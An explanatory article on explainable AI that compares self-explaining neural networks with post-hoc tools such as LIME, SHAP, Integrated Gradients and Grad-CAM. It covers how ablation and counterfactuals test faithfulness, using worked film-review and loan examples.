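# Self-explaining neural networks and how feature ablation and counterfactuals test them

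## What counts as an explanation of a network's decision

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score. Large networks contain millions of adjustable numbers or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network flagged one patient's scan as suspicious and not another's. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to find the reasons, often by examining a finished network from outside. Others design self-explaining neural networks, which produce an explanation with each prediction. Such an explanation may still be wrong about the network, so researchers test it, mainly by removing parts of the input and by looking for small changes to the input that lead to a different output.

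### From features to a probability

A network's input is a list of numbers called features, such as the annual income on a loan application, the brightness of a pixel in an image, or the presence of a word in a text. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the features by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the probabilities fit the known answers.

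A small example network classifies film reviews as negative or not, using two features. A is 1 if the review contains "awful" and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for "boring". A single hidden unit computes h = max(0, 1 − A − B), which equals 1 when both words are missing and 0 otherwise. The logit for "negative" is 4 − 8h, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). This probability is 0.98 if the review contains at least one of the words and 0.02 if it contains neither, so the network follows the rule "A or B".

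An attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to the output. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes it as a list of numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The attribution is easy if a review contains "awful" but not "boring", since "awful" should get all the credit. When both words appear, the right scores are much less obvious, even though every step of the computation is visible.

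### Explanations built in and explanations computed afterwards

A self-explaining model outputs an explanation as part of making its prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, where the output is a sum of features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. They keep the sum but use a neural network to compute new weights for each input. For a loan application, such a network might add +1.2 for income and −2.0 for unpaid debts, which gives a logit of −0.8 and a refusal. These two contributions are the explanation, and the network computed the refusal from them.

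A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. A bank with an ordinary network could feed it hundreds of slightly altered copies of one application, record the outputs, and fit a simple formula to them. LIME, a widely used tool, works roughly this way, while SHAP and the gradient methods compute their scores differently. The formula approximates the network near that application, well or badly, but plays no part in the bank's decisions.

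Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" among the names for the built-in kind. They also warn that a separate part for computing contributions does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful. Without further constraints, they may reflect accidental correlations or tangled interactions between features. In the loan example, the +1.2 for income did enter the sum, but the network computed the weight behind it from the whole application, so the applicant's postcode could have affected the number labelled "income".

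### Removing a feature and searching for another outcome

Feature ablation means removing or blanking a feature and measuring how the model's output changes. If a review contains only "awful", removing that word by setting A to 0 lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.98 to 0.02. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods are based on this idea. They trace it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", in which an investigator removes a suspected cause and checks whether the effect disappears.

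Most networks cannot accept a gap in the input, so a removed feature has to be replaced with another value, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can affect which features appear to matter. Covert and colleagues encountered this problem with images of handwritten digits, where black pixels have the value zero. The empty space at the top of a four distinguishes it from a nine, so those black pixels ought to count. But when the baseline is zero, "removing" a black pixel replaces it with an identical one, so its score is always zero.

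A counterfactual is a version of an input that has been changed, usually as little as possible, so that the model gives a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. The applicant can act on that information or contest the decision without knowing how the network works internally. Wachter et al. add that one decision usually has several counterfactuals, and that the nearest may not be the most helpful, for instance if it involves something the applicant cannot change.

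Ablation makes a change chosen in advance and records what happens to the output, while a counterfactual search starts with a chosen output and looks for a change that produces it. The results can differ greatly. Blanking the refused applicant's income would most likely leave the refusal standing and reveal nothing about £45,000. However, a single counterfactual covers only the features that happened to change, and Covert and colleagues point out that it takes many of them to show the influence of every feature.

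Engineers also use "ablation" to mean removing a component of a system to see how much worse the system performs. Allen Newell borrowed the word from biology in this sense in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Most machine-learning papers still contain an "ablation study", in which the researchers drop a layer or a term of the training objective, often retrain, and compare accuracy. This shows whether the component improves accuracy, but not why the network refused a particular loan. Retraining without an input feature such as income does not show how much the original network relied on it either, because the new network may do well by using something the original ignored.

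### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. If a developer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations written by people, its explanations will probably be plausible, because the training rewards resemblance to human ones. But nothing in this setup makes them reflect how the classifier reached its output.

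An explanation can be useful even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. In fact, it colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with sensible-looking colouring, and their decisions improve, even though the colouring has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Sun treats helpfulness to the user as a third quality, utility, with its own tests.

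The same gap does harm in other settings. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested something close to this in a user study with domain experts and showed that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a problematic model.

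Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer along with an accurate account of how it got there. That account is valuable because it exposes the fault, but it may strike a reader as absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, since raters can only compare an explanation with the reasons they would have had.

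Jacovi and Goldberg's most important recommendation for self-explaining networks is that nobody should accept the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. They want built-in explanations to be tested in the same way as post-hoc ones. They cite attention, a mechanism that computes weights for the different parts of an input, as a warning. Some researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation, until experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect either kind of explanation to be perfect, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They suggest measuring how faithful it is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

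*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The colouring system fails this test because random words don't help an observer predict what the model will do with the next text.

### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation that picks out features can be right in two ways. The features are sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the other features change, and necessary if removing them changes the prediction. For example, *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) notes that air is necessary for human life and that being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. Air is not sufficient for human life, however, and being a mammal is not necessary for having a spine, since many other animals have one.

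The film-review network shows the same separation. Take a review that contains both "awful" and "boring", and use 0 as the baseline.

| Words left in the review | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| "awful" and "boring" | 0.98 |
| "awful" only | 0.98 |
| "boring" only | 0.98 |
| neither | 0.02 |

"Awful" is sufficient for the verdict because the verdict stays the same whatever happens to "boring". It is not necessary, because removing it alone does not change the verdict. The same is true of "boring". Only the pair is necessary, because changing the verdict requires removing both words. The nearest counterfactual is the review without either word.

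*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) puts this in terms of "sufficient reasons", the minimal sets of features that fix the prediction whatever values the others take. A feature is necessary only if it belongs to every sufficient reason. Here the sufficient reasons are {A} and {B}, which share no features, so no feature is necessary.

For models that output a number, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with distances. Here f(x) is the model's output on the input x, f_S(x) is its average output when only the features in a set S keep their values, and f_∅ is its average output when no features do. The set S is sufficient if f_S(x) lies within a tolerance ε of f(x), and necessary if the output without S lies within ε of f_∅. For "awful", the first distance is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, a perfect score, and the second is 0.98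 − 0.02 = 0.96, about as bad as possible. This version of necessity is stricter than the plain one because removing S must bring the output back to about f_∅.

An evaluator who removes one word at a time from the two-word review sees no change either time, and could conclude that neither word mattered. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network with this structure to show that removal methods can underestimate features whose contribution has reached its maximum. The problem is not limited to toy networks. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes an optimisation procedure for constructing pairs of input features that behave this way. According to that paper, a fair attribution splits the credit equally between the two features.

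A feature can be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a model with three on-off features that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three on, the total is 0.6. Switching off x₁ lowers it to 0.2 and changes the output, so x₁ is necessary. But x₁ alone contributes only 0.4, which is below the threshold, so it is not sufficient.

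Real explanations rarely meet either condition in every case, so researchers measure how often they do. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) describe a classifier that labels a landscape "savannah" and gives "contains a zebra" as the reason. The explanation's sufficiency is the share of zebra pictures that the classifier labels "savannah". That share depends on which pictures the classifier is given, so an explanation that holds in one place may fail in another. Dasgupta et al. suggest that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

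### Two uses for the same operations

Designers can use ablation and counterfactuals while training a network. An ordinary network's training data may not include inputs with half their features blanked. Such inputs are then out-of-distribution, and the network's response to them may mean little. Designers can address this by leaving out random features during training, so that the network learns to predict from what remains. Covert and colleagues prove that, if this training fully succeeds, the output with features missing equals the average output over the values those features would plausibly take. This requires that the choice of what to leave out not depend on the input or the answer. Designers can also use counterfactuals in training, for example by having the network output an altered input alongside each prediction.

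The same operations can test an explanation afterwards. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features, recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability, and measured how closely the drops matched their network's own relevance scores. Mothilal and Tan tested attributions with counterfactuals. There is evidence that a feature is necessary if changing it alone can flip the prediction, and that it is sufficient if changes to all the other features cannot. On income and credit data, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

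A good test result is harder to interpret when the network's training and the test use the same operation. If designers trained the network to handle zeros in place of missing features, a test that also uses zeros partly measures how well that training worked. A different baseline, or a counterfactual search that played no part in the training, is a harder test of the explanation.

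## Deciding whether to build the explanation in or compute it afterwards

A team that wants explanations can design a self-explaining network, or train an ordinary network and apply a post-hoc tool to it. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that industry mostly uses post-hoc tools, even for loans and insurance. Researchers disagree about whether it should, and much of the disagreement is about what these tools compute.

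### How the main post-hoc tools work

Occlusion is the simplest way to compute an explanation afterwards. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slides a grey square across an image and records the classifier's output at each position. If the score for "dog" falls sharply, the square is covering something the classifier relied on. For text, the same procedure deletes one word at a time and scores each word by how much the output changes. If a film review contains both "awful" and "boring", and either word alone is enough for the verdict, both words score zero because deleting just one leaves the output unchanged.

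LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), changes several features at once. It first represents the input as parts that are either present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It switches off random sets of parts, runs the model on each altered copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, using only a few parts so that a person can read the result, and takes the fitted coefficients as the attribution.

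The two-word review has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best fit gives each word 0.48. It also predicts an impossible probability of 1.22 for the full review, because no sum of separate word scores can represent "A or B". If the empty review counts only a tenth as much as the others, because it is furthest from the original, each word's score drops to about 0.15, although the network has not changed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too nonlinear, even close to the input, for any such formula to be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

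LIME's designers chose its weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took theirs from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Their tool, SHAP, treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. It adds features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every possible order. The score of feature i, out of M features, is

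φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f_{S∪{i}}(x) − f_S(x) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f_S(x) is the output when only the features in S keep their values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For "awful" in the two-word review, S is either empty or contains only "boring", and both fractions equal ½. With 0 as the baseline, adding "awful" to an empty review raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98. Adding it to a review that already contains "boring" doesn't change the probability. So "awful" scores ½ × 0.96 + ½ × 0 = 0.48. "Boring" scores the same, and the two scores add up to 0.96, the difference in probability between the full review and the empty one.

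An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, so SHAP usually estimates from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's fit with different weights, which make the formula exact for the full input and the empty one. It is also hard to compute f_S, which Lundberg and Lee define as the average output given the features that remain. The usual shortcut treats features as independent of one another, so on loan data it can pair a very low income with a very large mortgage.

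Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs. Gradient methods also need access to its internals, because they calculate how fast the output changes with each feature. In the two-word review, the hidden unit is zero and stays zero under any slight change, so the gradient for both words is zero and the method fails in the same way as occlusion.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid it by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method is called Integrated Gradients:

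IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients starts the film-review network at the empty review, the baseline, and raises both words together from 0 to 1. Over the first half of the path, the logit climbs from −4 to 4 and its gradient for each word is 8. Over the second half, the gradient is 0. Each word's gradient averages 4 over the whole path, so each word scores 4, and the two scores add up to the logit's total rise of 8. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation.

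*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients at a later stage of the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, that records where it responded. Grad-CAM takes the last set of these maps, typically 14 by 14 cells, and weights each map by the gradient of the class's logit, averaged over the map's cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 2 and 1 in the two maps scores 0.8, while a cell with values of 0 and 3 totals −0.6, which is set to 0. The scores form a blurry heat map of the regions that count in favour of the class. In one of the paper's examples, this map closely resembles an occlusion map but takes a small fraction of the computation.

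These tools can give different explanations of the same prediction even when used correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because neither number raises the output without the other. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

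Mathematical theorems have not settled the matter either. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties they consider desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients is similarly unique, based on other properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to that claim, and proves replacements for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what stands in for an absent feature and which altered inputs count as nearby. It cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

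### The case for building the explanation in

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known argument against post-hoc explanation. She objects to using black boxes, models that are either too complicated for anyone to follow or trade secrets, to help decide matters such as bail, parole or medical care. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same function and make the black box unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a defendant cannot tell whether their own case is in the other 10%.

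An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still identify the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear model could easily have attributed an effect of age to race.

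She also objects that the score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which many judges may not know, and that it depends on more than 130 entries on a form. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin instead recommends a model simple enough to read. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Larger gains came from reading the models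 to find and correct errors in the data.

This is a strong case for three-rule lists but a weaker one for self-explaining neural networks. A rule list is its own complete explanation, while a self-explaining network usually puts one readable step on top of many unreadable ones. Madsen and colleagues make this point about attention. The attention weights enter a simple sum, but they multiply intermediate results, and the layers that produced those results can move information from one word's position to another's, so a large weight at the position of "awful" may reflect a different word. For images, Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they start from.

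Some post-hoc tools have also failed experimental tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are heat maps of attributions for images. They replaced a trained classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that explains the trained network should change when the network's weights do. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM alone did change, so those methods passed the test.

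In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between input and baseline, so with a black baseline the input image remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces maps much like those of some saliency methods. In a second test, they trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise it.

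Later work narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also vary with how the experimenter draws the random weights. Failing the check is still a good reason not to use a tool on that task, but passing is weak evidence in its favor because it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

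The last argument for building the explanation in relies on the fact that data rarely single out one model. Rudin calls all the models whose accuracy is close to the best the "Rashomon set". Suppose that "awful" and "boring" always appear together in the training reviews. One network might learn to use only "awful" and another only "boring". They are equally accurate, but a correct attribution for a two-word review gives 0.96 to "awful" and nothing to "boring" in the first network, and the reverse in the second. The attributions conflict because the networks use different words. This becomes a problem when someone explains a black box by fitting a simpler model to its outputs, because the simpler model may reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake.

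A self-explaining network lowers that risk because its explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. But the trained network is only one member of the Rashomon set, and training the same design again may produce a network that relies on other features. Rudin draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Rashomon set, which is that if many different models are nearly as good as the best, one of them is probably simple. This is her theory of why interpretable models do well in so many fields, and it does not guarantee that anyone can find the simple model in a given case.

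### The case for explaining a finished model

A bank that replaces its black box with an interpretable model learns nothing about why the old model refused last year's applicants. It needs a post-hoc method for that, as does a regulator or journalist who can query a model but not retrain it. Madsen and colleagues add that many firms lack the expertise to design their own interpretable networks. These firms can realistically choose either a basic model such as a decision tree, which may not be competitive, or a capable network that somebody else has trained.

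A post-hoc tool also leaves the model unchanged. Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, produced similar heat maps but required a particular architecture, so users had to alter and retrain their network. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two on a standard image classifier. Altering it for CAM raised the share of wrong first guesses from 30.4% to 33.4%, while Grad-CAM left it at 30.4% and located objects slightly better when judged on that first guess. This shows that building in an explanation can reduce accuracy, though the size of the loss comes from a single network and may not hold for others. In Rudin's examples, the loss was close to zero.

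Even an imperfect explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words it relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine. She concedes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem.

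The classifier's developers could also check LIME's explanation by deleting "Posting" from a message and seeing whether the output changed. Many post-hoc claims are predictions about how a model's output will change when its input does, so anyone who can run the model can test them.

### Using model runs to check post-hoc claims

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a method for checking explanations from systems in which a large language model chooses explanation tools, runs them on another model and writes up the results for a user. These write-ups tend to be fluent even when the tools are wrong. FAX splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones with up to three tool calls each. The tests either edit the input and rerun the model, or search for a counterfactual and confirm it by running the model. FAX keeps the claims that pass, removes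 or rewrites the ones that fail, and drops or hedges the rest.

Kim and colleagues call the testing tools "inherently faithful" because running the model shows whether a statement such as "with this edit, the model chooses that action" is true. They describe a trade-off between these tests, which answer narrow questions about single edits, and SHAP, which can survey every feature at once but may be wrong. They therefore use SHAP to generate claims and run the model to determine which ones to show the user.

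The researchers tested FAX on three agents that play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. The language model behind FAX also evaluated the explanations. It read each one and predicted what the agent would do in five altered situations, and the researchers then ran the agent to check the predictions. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best rival system. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running any tests gave 18%, about the same as leaving the draft alone. The improvement therefore came from the testing, though the study didn't include a system that made the same number of extra model runs without aiming them at particular claims. FAX also used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the same system without verification.

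More than half of the predictions still failed. The score is meant for comparing systems under this one protocol and does not measure what share of statements are true. FAX used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open language model from 2025, and a stronger model might design better tests.

FAX also has a logical gap, because it counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged. On the two-word film review, it would reject the claim that "awful" drove the verdict, then the same claim about "boring". The user would be left with no reason, even though each model run was accurate. Testing both words together would fix this, if someone thought to do it.

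### An attempt to leave the two camps behind

Madsen and colleagues argue that neither building explanations in nor computing them afterwards has succeeded. Built-in explanations have repeatedly been found to cover only part of the network. In their account, post-hoc researchers alternate between proposing new methods and debunking them. They compare the dispute to the seventeenth-century debate over whether light is a particle or a wave, and describe three newer directions that combine the two approaches.

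The first option is to keep an external explanation method but train the model so that the method explains it faithfully. For instance, an algorithm might remove unneeded features while the model learns to predict from the rest. However, an explainer trained alongside the model can learn to reveal the answer through its choice of features, a problem called label encoding.

Another option is to train the model so that the faithfulness of its explanations is easy to measure. Training on partly blanked inputs makes removal tests more meaningful, and researchers can then search for the explanation that scores best on them. This has been done with the general-purpose language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their architecture.

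Finally, a model can write an explanation along with its answer, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues use "self-explaining" only for this case, a narrower meaning than usual. They also worry about this case most, because training on human-written explanations rewards text that people find convincing.

In their position paper, Madsen and colleagues describe these directions as first and foremost ideas. The first two are still useful because they separate questions that the old debate treated as one. A team can retrain a model for the sake of its explanations without redesigning it. But both directions require access to training, so they don't help a regulator who has only the finished model. Both also depend on the chosen measure of faithfulness, and a search for the best-scoring explanation will exploit any flaw in that measure. Madsen and colleagues do not want to abolish the older approaches.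 They would praise a company that picks a model for its built-in explanations, as long as it also measures whether those explanations are faithful.

### Choosing a route

How much access someone has to a model often determines which approach they can use. If they can only send inputs and read outputs, they can still use occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactual searches. With the weights, they can also use gradients and Grad-CAM. Building an explanation in means training a new model, which requires data, computing power and people who know how to do it, and the explanation covers only the new model's decisions.

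If training is possible, the next consideration is the data. With a few dozen meaningful columns, such as age, income and number of missed payments, it is sensible to try a rule list or a points system first, since a neural network may be unnecessary. Photographs and free text are harder. A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so the designers have to decide what the explanation should be about, which takes knowledge of the field. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build, but she thinks analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

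The accuracy gap between black-box and interpretable models should be measured, since it was negligible in Rudin's projects but about three points for CAM. She has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A team can follow the milder rule voluntarily by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same held-out cases. It should also compare their explanations, since [built-in ones do not always do better](#) in such tests.

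The stakes affect this choice mostly because of what happens when an explanation is wrong. In drug discovery, a misleading attribution leads to a failed laboratory experiment, which exposes the error. Madsen and colleagues consider post-hoc tools reasonable there. A defendant or loan applicant usually has no such check, which favours a model whose reasons people can read directly. If a large network can't be replaced, the fallback is to test the important claims in each post-hoc explanation by running the model, including on combinations of features.

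The law pushes lenders in the same direction. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) note in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that American lenders must give a specific reason for refusing credit, however complex their model is. They take this to mean that the reason must be completely faithful. Because faithful reasons also help competitors copy the model, they propose adding extra conditions to the reasons. If the real rule refuses anyone with an income below 5,000, the applicant might read "income below 5,000 and aged 20 or under". Zhong and colleagues count this as faithful because the stated conditions guarantee a refusal. In the terms used for attributions, the conditions are sufficient, but the age condition is not necessary, so a 20-year-old who reapplies a year later on the same income will be refused again.

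## Building a network whose output is a sum of weighted features

A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal could use linear regression, with a fixed weight θᵢ for each feature:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret this model. Its features are measured quantities, each weight shows how far and in which direction its feature moves the output, and adding the contributions keeps them separate. But because the weights are fixed, an extra £1,000 of income changes the output by the same amount for someone with no debts as for someone close to bankruptcy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generalize the formula in stages until it becomes a self-explaining neural network (SENN).

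### From fixed weights to a network that sets them

The first step is to let a neural network set the weights for each input. Without the constant, the formula becomes f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)xᵢ. Statisticians already called such formulas varying-coefficient models, as Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) point out in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*.

This change alone would remove what made regression easy to interpret. For any black-box network F, one could set the income weight to F(x) divided by income and all the other weights to zero. The sum would then equal F(x) for anyone with an income, and the explanation would attribute the whole output to income, whatever F computes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, their model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network.

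They also replace raw features such as pixels with concepts. A concept encoder h(x) turns an image into a short list of numbers, each measuring how strongly something such as a diagonal stroke is present. The encoder can be a set of filters designed by experts, a set of distances to example images, or a trained network. For a table of meaningful columns it can simply pass the input through, so that h(x) = x. The model is then

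f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Finally, an aggregation function g can take the place of the plain sum, although the experiments all used a sum. The explanation of a prediction is the list of k concept values with their weights. The definition of a self-explaining model sets five conditions:

1. The function g is monotone and additively separable, so no term alters the effect of another.
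2. Increasing a term θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) never lowers the output.
3. The weights change slowly compared with the concepts. Close to any input x₀, ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for some constant L, which may differ from one x₀ to another.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is something a person can interpret.
5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum meets the first two conditions automatically. The last two are matters of judgement, especially when the network learns its own concepts. For learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train a second network to reconstruct the input from the concepts, so that the concepts keep the relevant information. They also push the first network towards keeping most concepts inactive for any one input. They show the reader the training examples that activate each concept most strongly, and the reader has to guess from those what the concept means.

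### The penalty that makes a weight act like a slope

The third condition takes extra work during training. In linear regression a weight is also a slope, because raising income by one unit changes the output by exactly the income weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to mean the same thing in the neighbourhood of each input, so they penalise the network for any mismatch between its true slopes and the slopes its weights imply:

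L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The first term, ∇ₓf(x), is how fast the output changes with each input feature, and Jₕ(x) is how fast each concept does. Training minimises L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h, where L_y is the prediction error, L_h covers the quality of the concepts, and λ and ξ set the strength of the L_θ and L_h penalties.

When h(x) = x, the product rule shows what the penalty measures. The true slope for feature j is

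∂f/∂xⱼ = θⱼ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ

The first part is the weight shown in the explanation. The second part is the effect that feature j has by changing all the weights, and the penalty is the size of this hidden effect across the features. The penalty is zero if the weights don't change, but also if their changes cancel out in the sum, so it only approximately enforces the third condition.

### An exact sum that misleads an applicant

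Suppose a lender uses such a network with h(x) = x and approves any application with a logit of at least 0.5. One applicant gets this explanation (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Debt | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Late payments | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to 0.4, so the lender refuses. Setting debt's weight to zero gives a logit of 1.0, which suggests that the applicant would have got the loan without the debt. The applicant pays it off and reapplies. But the network computes its weights from the new application, and the income weight drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Income now contributes 1.0, debt contributes nothing and late payments still contribute −0.6, so the logit is still 0.4 and the lender refuses again.

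Both sums were exact. The explanation misled the applicant because the weight on income depended on debt, and nothing in the table showed it.

Whether the penalty would have prevented this depends on how the income weight changes with debt. If the weight equals 0.5 + 0.3 × debt, then for this applicant the two effects of debt cancel and the true slope is zero, while the reported weight is −0.6. Training would tend to reduce this mismatch of 0.6. But the income weight might stay at 0.8 for any debt near 1 and fall only when the debt is below one half. The penalty at this applicant's data would then be zero, because it measures only the effect of small changes around an input, and paying off the whole debt is a large change.

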